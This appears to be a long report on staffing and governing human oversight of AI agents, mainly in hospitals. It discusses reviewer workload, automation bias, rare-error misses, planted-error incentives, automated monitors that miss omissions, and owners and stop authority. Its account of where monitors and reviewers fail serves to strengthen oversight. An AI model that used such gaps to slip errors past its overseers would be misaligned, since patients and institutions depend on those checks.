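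An agent that opens and closes switches to reroute electricity would be complex and very tightly coupled, because supply and demand on a grid must match continuously and one overloaded line can push its load onto the next. A person watching a screen could do little once a bad sequence had begun. Most of the oversight would have to come earlier, through limits on what the agent may switch and rehearsals of running the grid without it. An agent that plans tree-trimming for the same utility would not need these measures.

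An advisory targeting system is complex because it combines data from many sources, and a reviewer can rarely see which of them produced a recommendation. Its coupling depends mostly on how people use it. The process is loosely coupled when reviewers have a day to examine each target, but becomes tightly coupled when they have a few minutes and are under pressure to approve. Complexity and coupling don't measure whether an action can be undone, and a strike can't be. Oversight should assess irreversibility separately, because even a slow process needs a check before an irreversible act. The lesson about time pressure also applies to agents, but an advisory system provides no evidence about how to stop an agent.

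### How strong is the evidence?

The original case studies cannot show that the practices cause the safety. The Berkeley group decided that its organisations were highly reliable before it began, as Bourrier explains, and never set out to compare them with a larger sample. If accident-prone navies also let junior sailors halt flights, the practice can't explain the difference in safety, but researchers who visit only safe ships can't find out whether they do. Roberts adds in *Organizing for Reliability* that the group studied parts of larger organisations, which were not necessarily typical of the whole.

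Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, goes further and says that organisations which followed high-reliability principles "religiously" had some of the worst accidents of the past 30 years. The examples are the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery and the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. If those companies did practise the principles, the principles are not enough, but a company that endorses a principle may not practise it. Leveson also chose cases because they failed, just as the Berkeley group chose theirs because they succeeded, so neither set of cases shows how often organisations with and without these habits have accidents.

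Practice may not match high-reliability theory even in air traffic control, one of the theory's founding cases. *High Reliability Organizations in a Changing World*, a 2024 study, reports a gap between the two. IFATCA (2025), the international federation of air traffic controllers, considers air traffic control an ideal case for comparing them.

The main attempts to measure the theory have come from hospitals. Timothy Vogus and Sutcliffe published the Safety Organizing Scale in 2007. It has nine questions about what colleagues on a ward do, such as whether they talk about mistakes and know one another's skills. In their study of nurses in American hospitals, units with higher scores later reported fewer medication errors and patient falls. Vogus and Sutcliffe found in a companion paper that the link with fewer medication errors was stronger where nurses trusted their manager or followed standard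 care plans.

These studies compare units that follow the theory's recommendations to different degrees, and the researchers collected the scores before the period in which they counted errors. This makes the studies better evidence than case studies, but they don't prove cause, because a well-staffed unit might both talk more about mistakes and make fewer of them. Another weakness is that the error counts rely on staff reports. Nurses who discuss mistakes openly ought to report more of them, in which case the true benefit is larger than it looks. But if nurses on some units rate their colleagues kindly and also leave errors unreported, part of the apparent benefit may not be real. Only a count that doesn't rely on staff reports, such as a review of patient records, could settle this.

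Evaluations of hospital-wide safety programmes report large improvements. Muething, Goudie and colleagues (2012) followed Cincinnati Children's Hospital while it introduced error-prevention training, closer involvement of leaders and better analysis of what had gone wrong. Serious safety events became much rarer. Cropper, Harb and colleagues (2018) reported that such events fell to zero over nine years at an Iowa health system that introduced safety huddles, coaches and rounds.

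Such improvements would be impressive for almost any safety measure, but each study compares a single organisation before and after its programme, over years when hospitals elsewhere were also trying to become safer. Each programme changed many things at once, so nobody can tell which of the five principles helped, if any did. Hospital staff also decided which events counted as serious departures from good care, and their standards could have drifted unintentionally. A result of exactly zero makes this concern stronger.

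These habits more likely than not make hospital wards somewhat safer, but the evidence is too weak to say by how much, and none of these studies involved an AI agent. The evidence best supports the Near-miss claim, because discussing small errors is close to the centre of what the Safety Organizing Scale measures. For the Workload, Authority and Rehearsed stop claims, this research has vivid examples from the carriers but hardly any numbers.

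### From aircraft carriers to AI

Dietterich made one of the earlier attempts to apply these ideas to AI. He had read that the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with an automated defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and that the US Navy afterwards adopted high-reliability practices in training crews for such ships. He concluded that institutions should not deploy AI where the people around it cannot achieve high reliability.

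*Robust human organizations* gives the example of an advisory system, the face recognition software that South Wales Police used at 15 public events. It correctly picked out 234 people with outstanding warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91 percent of its alerts were wrong. Staff with time to check each alert might cope with this, but an officer with the same software in a body camera, facing someone who may be armed, could not. The software is equally accurate in both cases and only the organisation around it differs, which is the strongest reason to treat readiness as a property of the institution rather than of the product.

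Dietterich also proposed that AI systems monitor staff for overconfidence and fading attention, and have the power to halt operations. Perrow's objection to extra safeguards seems to apply here. If a hospital installs a second AI system to monitor the staff who oversee the first, it has more parts that can interact, and someone has to oversee the second system too.

More recent work looks at the agents themselves rather than the people around them. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* that engineers borrow from organisation theory when they design groups of agents, while allowing for how agents differ from employees. For medical work, they compare agents that each imitate a specialist with agents that each handle one step of a fixed workflow. Specialist agents can debate a case, while the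 fixed workflow is predictable, which makes it easier to trace faults and enforce rules. The workflow is the more linear design in Perrow's terms, and a hospital with few trained reviewers would have good reason to prefer it.

Xian and colleagues call an organising principle constructive only if, on average across a set of tasks, a system performs better with it than with a baseline principle. Their paper offers preliminary arguments rather than results, so it doesn't test high-reliability theory, but their definition describes an experiment that could. A hospital group could hold a daily meeting about an AI agent's small errors at some of its sites, plant the same errors in discharge plans at every site, and count how many each site catches.

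### Doubt and slack against ease and speed

High-reliability researchers and adoption researchers agree on the value of training and supportive leaders, but they interpret a smooth launch differently. Under the adoption frameworks, a case manager who approves the discharge agent's plans quickly and without complaint is a success. In an organisation preoccupied with failure, the same behaviour would be a reason to plant a few errors in the plans and check whether the case manager catches them. Staff who keep questioning the agent's work slow its introduction, but they are also the most likely to notice its mistakes.

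The conflict over spare capacity is harder to settle because it involves money. Aircraft carriers deliberately kept some spare capacity, mostly by training people to do other jobs as well as their own. A hospital that buys an agent to save staff time may want to remove that capacity. Rochlin and colleagues observed that managers who prize efficiency tend to regard overlapping jobs as waste and remove them. On an ordinary day these managers will appear to be right, because a second person checking the work finds nothing and so seems unnecessary.

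The evidence doesn't settle whether adoption research or high-reliability research gives the better advice. Adoption studies rarely measure errors, and high-reliability studies have seldom compared organisations well enough to explain them. Until there is better evidence, coupling and reversibility are a reasonable basis for choosing between the two approaches. Where staff have hours to correct a minor mistake, as with most of the discharge agent's work, a hospital can favour ease of use and check a sample. Where an agent acts within seconds or does something irreversible, the institution should pay for the time staff spend questioning its work and the time they spend idle, and include both in the agent's cost before deciding whether it saves anything.

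## How many people does oversight take, and with what skills?

Suppose an AI agent at a hospital group takes 2,000 actions a day, such as ordering walkers and booking nurse visits, and gets 1 percent of them wrong. That makes 20 errors a day. If a proper check takes three minutes, checking every action takes 100 staff hours a day. If each reviewer can manage six hours of careful checking a day, the group needs about 17 reviewers.

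Three minutes is a modest allowance. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider health care, reports that clinicians in simulations took 4.5 minutes on average to edit a draft note. At that pace, checking the agent's work would take 150 hours a day.

The group could instead check a random 10 percent of actions. This takes ten hours a day, or about two people, but on an average day the 200 sampled actions contain two errors. If reviewers spot 70 percent of the errors they see, they catch 1.4 of the day's 20 errors, compared with 14 if they checked every action. Each caught error takes about seven hours of staff time either way, so random sampling saves money only by letting more errors through.

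### Choosing what to check

Reviewers do much better if they can start with the actions most likely to be wrong or to cause harm. The table is based on the assumption that the riskiest 200 actions contain 12 of the 20 errors and the riskiest 160 contain 11.

| What reviewers check | Staff hours a day | Errors they see | Errors they catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 actions | 100 | 20 | 14 |
| A random 200 | 10 | 2 | 1.4 |
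| The riskiest 200 | 10 | 12 | 8.4 |
| The riskiest 160 and a random 40 of the rest | 10 | 11.2 | 7.8 |

The amount of staff time oversight takes depends heavily on how well cases are ranked for review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audit questions, such as whether an intensive care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and a confidence level, and an oversight policy determined which verdicts went to a clinician. Two of the systems had almost the same accuracy without review, at 72.8 and 72.5 percent. To reach 76 percent, one needed clinicians to review 39.2 percent of cases and the other 29.6 percent, probably because the second system's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. If a hospital had 2,000 cases a day and each review took three minutes, that difference would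 come to nearly ten staff hours a day, which a buyer could not tell from the accuracy figures alone.

The last row of the table catches about half an error fewer a day because it keeps a small random sample, which is the only way to learn what the ranking misses. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on US food assistance payments, using an AI that cannot detect some kinds of error. Even when the AI flagged every error of the kinds it could detect, reviewing only its flags brought 21 jurisdictions to their target, compared with 27 when reviewers also did ordinary checks. In the hospital example, the 40 random checks would find an unflagged error about once a week.

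Full checking takes seven staff hours per caught error, so it is worthwhile if the average missed error would lose the hospital more time than that. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) sets out a similar calculation, in which nine three-minute lookups per draft are worthwhile once more than 4.5 percent of drafts contain an error that would lose ten hours. A patient's fall because nobody ordered a walker loses far more than seven hours, while a phone call booked for the wrong afternoon loses much less. Averaging the two hides this difference, which is another reason to rank.

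### More actions than anyone can read

The Workload claim is that reviewers miss more errors once an agent produces more actions than they have time to check. It draws on the idea of slack from adoption research and on the example of the aircraft carriers, where people with spare attention caught wrong settings. A hospital could test the claim by planting known errors and recording what share reviewers catch as each person's daily load rises. The claim would be wrong if that share stayed the same even when reviewers had well under three minutes per action.

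Part of the claim must be true, because nobody can catch an error in an action that nobody opens. The rest is about what reviewers do under pressure, and it could be false, because good reviewers might skim skilfully and miss very little.

Oversight staffing matters for most agents already in use. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74 percent of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

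The closest experimental evidence comes from programmers. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks provided, which participants knew covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of these 71 tasks (39 percent). They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not.

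This fits the claim but doesn't prove it, because the participants chose how long to spend, and someone who suspects a defect will look for longer. More worryingly, the participants could not tell when they had done badly. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. A manager who asks reviewers whether they are keeping up may therefore get a sincere but wrong answer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", in which agents outpace the people checking them, and warns that it can begin long before any particular failure gets through.

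### Why people miss rare errors

The 70 percent catch rate in the example matches the rate measured in a study at one American breast screening clinic. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists. They spread the images over nine months so that cancers made up about 1 percent of cases. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. When six of the radiologists later read the same 100 images in a single session, where half the cases showed cancer, they missed 12 percent of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed.

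The two readings differed in the frequency of cancer, but in the second the radiologists also knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, which seems right. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites similar laboratory evidence from a mock baggage-screening task, in which misses rose fourfold when targets fell from 50 percent of bags to 1 percent.

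When an agent improves, reviewers can therefore catch a smaller share of its errors, even if fewer errors get through overall. If errors fell from 20 a day to two and reviewers then missed half instead of 30 percent, one error a day would get through instead of six. But a hospital that assumes the old catch rate still holds will overestimate how safe it has become.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists experiments in which showing people which parts of a display they had not looked at, or making them wait before answering, did not stop them from missing rare targets. Locking a hospital's approve button for 30 seconds may not solve the problem either. Planting extra targets worked better. When 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10 percent of trials, adding 50 planted Ts with feedback improved detection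 of the real ones. With two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often each kind appeared among the planted ones. Reviewers who regularly see planted cases of missing walkers may therefore get better at noticing missing walkers but not wrong addresses.

These benefits seemed to come from making targets feel more common rather than from the feedback. If so, ranking actions by risk should put more errors in front of reviewers and also help them spot those errors, because it raises the error rate in their pile from 1 percent to 6 percent. However, participants in these experiments were searching images, which differs from reading a discharge plan, and none of them was overseeing an agent.

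The coding study contains a hint of the same effect. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but in only one of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that the alertness an incident produces can wear off very fast.

### When the agent has already given an answer

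People can miss errors even when they are common. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* describes a study in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, four of which contained errors. According to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates, between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, and they sent 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts unedited. Three-quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe. On this evidence, a 70 percent catch rate is optimistic for reviewing text.

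Automation bias probably explains some of this, though the doctors may also have been reading quickly. In a cleaner test, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists score mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced readers scored about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82 percent to 46 percent. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats such results as suggestive rather than conclusive because they come from single or limited studies. Still, experience evidently reduced the harm from wrong suggestions but did not come close to removing it.

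Warning people about AI errors isn't enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which doctors trained in AI could choose to consult a language model. The model's advice contained errors for one group but not for the control group. Patel, who writes a newsletter on health technology, gives the control group's diagnostic accuracy as 84.9 percent and the other group's as 14 percentage points lower. The trial shows that trained doctors still follow bad advice. Patel attributes the difference to AI exposure, but both groups received AI advice, so the trial doesn't show that the doctors would have done better without it.

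Alternatively, people could decide before they see the machine's answer, as Herrmann proposed for factories. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* found that performance on a face-matching task dropped steeply when the AI was wrong, and it cites preliminary evidence for deciding first. With an agent, this takes a lot of reviewers' time because they have to do some of the agent's work themselves. It makes most sense for a small sample of actions, where it would also give reviewers practice.

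### Practice, and what happens without it

The Skill claim is that reviewers who still practise the task without the agent catch more of its errors. It is based on the carriers' cross-trained officers and on adoption research that found training important. To test it, a hospital could randomly assign some case managers to arrange a few discharges a week by hand, then compare how many planted errors they and the other case managers find in the agent's plans. If both groups found equally many after a year, that would be evidence against the claim.

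Skill at the task seems to matter more than familiarity with AI. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, self-rated beginners in Python fixed 17 percent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact percentages are unreliable. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging with 20 residents, also found that more senior trainees were much less prone to automation bias. A hospital choosing overseers for a discharge agent should probably choose experienced case managers over AI enthusiasts.

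People can also lose skills they already have. The best-known evidence on this is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), in which Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced software for spotting polyps. They compared examinations that doctors performed without the software before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 percent of the later ones.

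A fall of six percentage points within months would be alarming if the software caused it, but the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between the two periods the study compared. Sánchez therefore calls the result a signal. The study also measured how well doctors worked alone, not how well they noticed the software's mistakes, and it didn't compare doctors who kept practising with doctors who stopped. The study makes the Skill claim more plausible but doesn't test its central prediction.

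In a separate randomised trial with 685 patients, similar software raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4 to 54.8 percent, so doctors who practise without it may miss adenomas they would otherwise have found. For colonoscopy, practice on simulators or recorded cases might be a better compromise. By contrast, arranging a discharge by hand takes an hour of a case manager's time and has little effect on the patient.

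### Paying people to look

Even reviewers with the skill and time to check an AI's work need a reason to do so. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school argue that this reason weakens as AI improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their model, and *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) restates and extends the mathematics.

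Let *p* be the probability that the AI gets a task wrong. A reviewer who puts in effort *e* catches an error with probability *q(e)*, so the final result is correct with probability 1 − *p*(1 − *q(e)*). The employer can't observe effort, so it pays a bonus *R* for each correct result.

A reviewer who approves everything unread still earns the bonus with probability 1 − *p*. Checking raises that probability by only *p* × *q(e)*, so it adds *R* × *p* × *q(e)* to the expected bonus. A reviewer who cares only about money will check if this amount exceeds the cost of the effort. As *p* shrinks, the bonus *R* has to grow in proportion to 1/*p* to keep the reviewer checking.

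Suppose a check takes $1 worth of a reviewer's effort and catches 70 percent of errors. If the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time, the bonus for a correct result must be at least $14 to make checking worthwhile for the reviewer. The minimum rises to $143 at a 1 percent error rate and $1,429 at 0.1 percent. The employer pays this bonus on nearly every task, because nearly every result is correct whether or not anyone checked it. For the agent with 2,000 actions a day and a 1 percent error rate, the employer would pay about $285,000 a day in bonuses for checks that take $2,000 worth of effort.

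No hospital would pay this, so the model is best understood as an argument against bonuses for accuracy rather than as a forecast of oversight costs. Yin and colleagues prove that any scheme that depends only on whether final results are correct needs payments that grow without limit as *p* approaches zero, although they may grow more slowly than 1/*p*.

They propose planting errors and paying reviewers to catch them. If 5 percent of actions contain a planted error, a bonus of about $29 for each one caught makes checking worth the reviewer's effort, at an expected cost of $1 per action or $2,000 a day. This incentive doesn't depend on the agent's own error rate. Reviewers must not be able to tell planted errors from real ones, and with an agent the hospital must also ensure that no planted error reaches a patient.

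There is some evidence for the central assumption, that people try less when the AI is better. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with a worse AI stayed more alert. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people reduced their effort when the AI was confident.

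The assumption that reviewers know the error rate is weaker. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models workers who misjudge the AI's ability and set their effort by what they believe. Such misjudgement seems common, given the programmers who confidently handed in defective code. Effort is also partly visible, since a hospital can see whether a reviewer opened a plan and for how long. The hospital could therefore pay reviewers for time spent checking, though an open plan doesn't prove that anyone read it.

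The model also treats inattention as a choice, which is its most doubtful assumption. The radiologists in the breast clinic had every reason to find cancers and still missed 30 percent. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* tested monetary rewards directly. Unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, but when reward and frequency conflicted, frequency had the stronger effect, so people can be paid to search carefully and still miss things.

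### People whose only job is to check

The Wharton model gives some support to the Independent checker claim, which is that institutions find failures sooner when they pay people to check and do not judge those people on output. A case manager with a target of 60 discharges a day falls behind by stopping to investigate one, and Gaube and colleagues warned about such targets. Someone outside the discharge team also has less reason to feel the embarrassment that Sagan described in the US military.

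The right way to test the claim is to compare how long it takes to detect failures at similar sites with and without independent checkers. Equal detection times would count against the claim, as would finding that patients and ward staff nearly always report failures before the checkers do.

No study appears to have made this comparison. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes research on AI oversight as divided between controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks and conceptual argument. Neither can show what an extra department does for a hospital. Of the three claims about staffing, this one has the weakest direct support, but institutions still act on the opposite view, as the US Defense Department did when it cut civilian-protection staff.

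Having people who only check also conflicts with the Skill claim, because they will gradually stop being case managers and will be further from the ward than the people who deal with patients. The obvious answer is rotation. Case managers could spend a few months as checkers, with a different boss and no discharge target, and then return to ordinary work.

### Can software do the checking?

Some of these staffing problems would disappear if automated monitors could replace reviewers, or if better screens let a few reviewers do the work of many. Serious evidence supports this view.

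Breast screening provides the strongest evidence on how many people oversight takes. As Sánchez reports, the MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and did 44 percent less reading. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common. The software ranked the images by risk, and most went to one radiologist while the riskiest went to two. The trial was therefore a large test of ranking, which reduced the number of reviewers without removing them. For a narrower task, detecting eye disease in 900 people with diabetes, an autonomous system met its targets with no specialist checking its results.

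People can make a good system worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone, especially at making decisions. Combinations tended to do well where the person alone was better than the AI. The AI in those experiments is now old, and progress since then has presumably made AI better than people at more tasks.

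Agarwal and colleagues later found that the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the rest. Showing people the AI's predictions added almost no further benefit. But in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checking court filings with an AI assistant made about half as many errors on several legal requirements and worked up to 34 percent faster. These results suggest that a tool that helps people find the relevant evidence can be more useful than one that tells them the answer.

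Better interfaces for overseeing agents have a weaker record. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that spells out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants who used it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. Faster checking lets the same staff cover more actions, but the added confidence is less welcome without a matching gain in accuracy.

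Automated monitors are already good at finding some kinds of error. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71 and the worst 30, and together the reviewers caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from a paper. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so the study doesn't show how much work the reviewers would leave for people.

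*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested AI monitors that compare a clinical note with the transcript of the consultation. Each monitor scored two versions of a note, one of them flawed, so guessing would pick out the flawed version 50% of the time. The monitors gave the flawed version the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing. The paper cites an experiment in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, although *For the record* suggests that people also find omissions hard to catch.

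People and AI monitors together miss fewer hazards than either would alone, if they miss different ones. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a person who catches 80 percent of hazards and an AI that catches 60 percent. Together they miss 8 percent, provided their mistakes are unrelated. A reviewer who sees the monitor's verdict first may simply agree with it, which would make their mistakes related.

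Fox and colleagues improved the monitors by having the software list every fact in the transcript and look for each one in the note, rather than asking it whether anything was missing. The more sensitive of their two methods flagged 36.9 percent of notes with an omission and 6.2 percent of sound ones. If those rates applied to the discharge agent and all 20 of its daily errors were omissions, the monitor would raise about 130 flags a day, of which only seven would be genuine. Checking them all would take six and a half hours. Reviewers who caught 70 percent of the genuine ones would stop about five of the 20 errors, compared with roughly one if they had spent the same time on a random sample.

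## Who must be answerable for an agent, and with what authority?

When reviewers catch an agent's errors, somebody still has to find the cause, change or withdraw the agent, and tell the supplier. The Named owner, Authority and Supplier claims concern who should do this and what powers they need.

### Six duties for one scheduling agent

Suppose a hospital's cardiology department has an agent that books, moves and cancels outpatient appointments. It reads referral letters to judge how urgent each patient is, writes directly to the clinic calendar and makes 300 changes a day. The table shows one reasonable way to assign the duties that the agent creates. The failures listed in the table are predictions rather than findings.

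| Duty | Holder | If nobody holds it | If two people hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the agent | Hospital AI committee | A department starts using the agent, and nobody has checked what it can change | IT approves the security, cardiology approves the usefulness, and each assumes the other looked at clinical risk |
| Own it | Outpatient services manager | Complaints go to the switchboard, the clinic and the IT help desk, and nobody adds them up | Each owner waits for the other to act |
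| Watch it daily | Senior booking clerk on duty | Errors surface when patients arrive on the wrong day | Each clerk checks less carefully because a colleague is checking too |
| Stop it | Any clerk, nurse or doctor in the clinic | Staff look for someone to ask while the agent keeps working | Little goes wrong, unless one person restarts what another has stopped |
| Retest it after an update | An analyst who doesn't report to the owner | The agent changes overnight and the old test results stay on file | The supplier and the hospital each rely on the other's tests |
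| Report faults | Patient safety officer | The supplier never hears, and other hospitals keep the same fault | Each assumes the other has sent the report |

Unlike other kinds of authority over an agent, the authority to stop it works better when many people hold it. Only the owner should be able to restart the agent, because the owner can first find out why someone stopped it.

The analyst is separate from the owner because a manager who has promised savings has a reason to accept a doubtful test result. The European Union's code of practice for companies that build general-purpose AI models divides responsibility similarly. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), those companies must assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people responsible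 enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code doesn't apply to a hospital that only uses an agent, but its resource requirement is worth copying.

### One name on the register

The Named owner claim is that people notice failures sooner where every agent is listed on a register and has one person answerable for it. It draws on Ali and colleagues' finding that unclear accountability discourages hospitals from adopting AI, and on Sagan's warning that guards may each rely on the others to stay alert.

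For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 people involved in introducing AI in health care, including clinicians, computer scientists and lawyers. They concluded that health systems define the work of monitoring and maintaining AI poorly, do it inconsistently and undervalue it. This makes it plausible that monitoring doesn't get done when nobody is responsible for it. The study did not measure how long failures lasted or whether naming an owner shortened them.

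The claim that agents' faults are noticed sooner when each agent has an owner should be tested by measuring time to detection. A hospital group with 40 agents could register them in random order, give each an owner on registration, and compare how long faults go unnoticed in agents with and without owners. The order has to be random because hospitals would otherwise start with their most important agents, which staff already watch closely. The claim would be wrong if faults went unnoticed for equally long in both groups. It would also be weakened if patients and clinic staff nearly always found the faults before the owners did.

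A register requires fewer resources than reviewers do. Scott, van der Vegt and colleagues (2025), in *Preparing healthcare organisations for using artificial intelligence effectively*, recommend one that lists each tool's current version, responsible staff, last review date, authorised users and purpose. However, "responsible staff" could mean a whole team, and the claim is that one person must be answerable.

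### Blame without control

Naming a person can also do harm if it turns them into the "moral crumple zone" that Passi and Singh warned of. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes the term from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the Three Mile Island accident. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, which made the accident much worse. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Plant managers had known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe but chose not to shut the reactor down. Within two weeks of the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming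 it mainly on human error. The presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant but also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures".

Elish's more recent example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver, who sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, then faced possible criminal charges.

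Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made mistakes, but argues that blame stopped with them instead of reaching the designers, managers and regulators who had shaped what the operators could see and do. Elish chose this and the other accidents to illustrate the idea, so we can't tell from them how often this happens.

Suppose the agent in the cardiology clinic moves a patient's check-up after a heart attack from two weeks away to two months away, and the patient dies in the meantime. The clerk on duty was supposed to check 300 changes that day, including this one, and the clerk's name is beside it, so an investigator will identify the clerk at once. It will take longer to identify the manager who set the clerk's workload, the committee that let the agent move urgent appointments, or the supplier that changed the model the night before, and it may be impossible if nobody recorded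 those decisions.

If a hospital makes the clerk the registered owner, the clerk will take the blame for the agent's failures without having the authority to prevent them. The owner needs to be able to refuse an update, limit what the agent may do and get more staff to check it. In the table, the owner is therefore a manager with a budget. After a year, it would be reasonable to ask what the owner has refused or changed. If the owner has done neither, the agent may have worked very well, or the owner may have had no real control over it.

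### Oversight that exists only on paper

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a person officially reviews an AI system's work but can't exercise independent judgement. They give five conditions for real oversight, which are easy to apply to the booking clerk:

- Expertise: can the clerk tell from a referral letter that a patient needs to be seen this week?
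- Time: checking 300 changes at one minute each takes five hours. Does the clerk have five hours?
- Evidence: does the clerk see the referral letter, or only the agent's summary of it?
- Authority: can the clerk reverse a change without asking a manager?
- Protection: what happened to the last clerk who paused the agent and turned out to be wrong?

A clerk who lacks any one of these may still tick every box on the screen. The hospital would then have a complete record of human review that provides almost no evidence of safety.

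Kasneci and Kasneci suggest tracking how long reviewers spend on each case, how many planted errors they find, and how often they override the system or escalate a concern. Planted errors are the most informative measure. The override rate alone can't show whether a clerk who overrides the agent once a month is inattentive or has an excellent agent.

The paper is a perspective piece with no new data, so it does not test its five conditions. They overlap heavily with the lists by Gaube and colleagues and by Passi and Singh. The most useful addition is protection for an overseer who stops the agent unnecessarily, which the other two lists cover in less detail.

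The time condition is the easiest to check from outside. *Avoiding Missteps*, an article from the American Hospital Association, describes an agent called ANNA that handles more than 140,000 patient calls a month for WellSpan Health, a US system of nine hospitals. It reports that a person reviews every interaction before the agent gets more autonomy. If that covers every call and each review takes three minutes, WellSpan needs 7,000 hours of review a month, or about 56 full-time reviewers, assuming each spends six hours a day checking calls for 21 working days. WellSpan may well have that many, or may review calls only when it introduces a new use, but a buyer who is promised human review should ask how many reviewers there are.

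### Clear roles and quick reactions

The Authority claim is that reviewers step in earlier when they can reject or stop an agent's work without asking permission. The claim comes from aircraft carriers, where the lowest-ranking sailor could halt flights.

A hospital could test whether authority to pause an agent helps staff stop it sooner by giving them that authority in a random half of its clinics and requiring them to phone the owner in the other half. It would then plant the same fault in every clinic and record the time between someone noticing it and the agent stopping. It should also count unnecessary pauses, which are a drawback of giving more people this authority. The claim would be wrong if staff with authority took as long as those without it, perhaps because they feared criticism or wanted a second opinion anyway. Even if the claim is true, the authority would help little where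 most of the delay comes before anyone notices the fault.

This claim is in tension with the Named owner claim. Clearly assigned roles make someone answerable, but they can slow a response if staff wait for the assigned person to act.

Psychologists have studied unclear roles for decades, mostly in ordinary jobs. In a meta-analysis published in 2000, Tubre and Collins found a correlation of about −0.21 between job performance and role ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about what one's job requires. This modest correlation is equivalent to about 4 percent of the variation in performance, and part of it may arise because managers explain less to staff who are doing badly. The research therefore gives some reason to define roles clearly, but little reason to think that better job descriptions would prevent many accidents.

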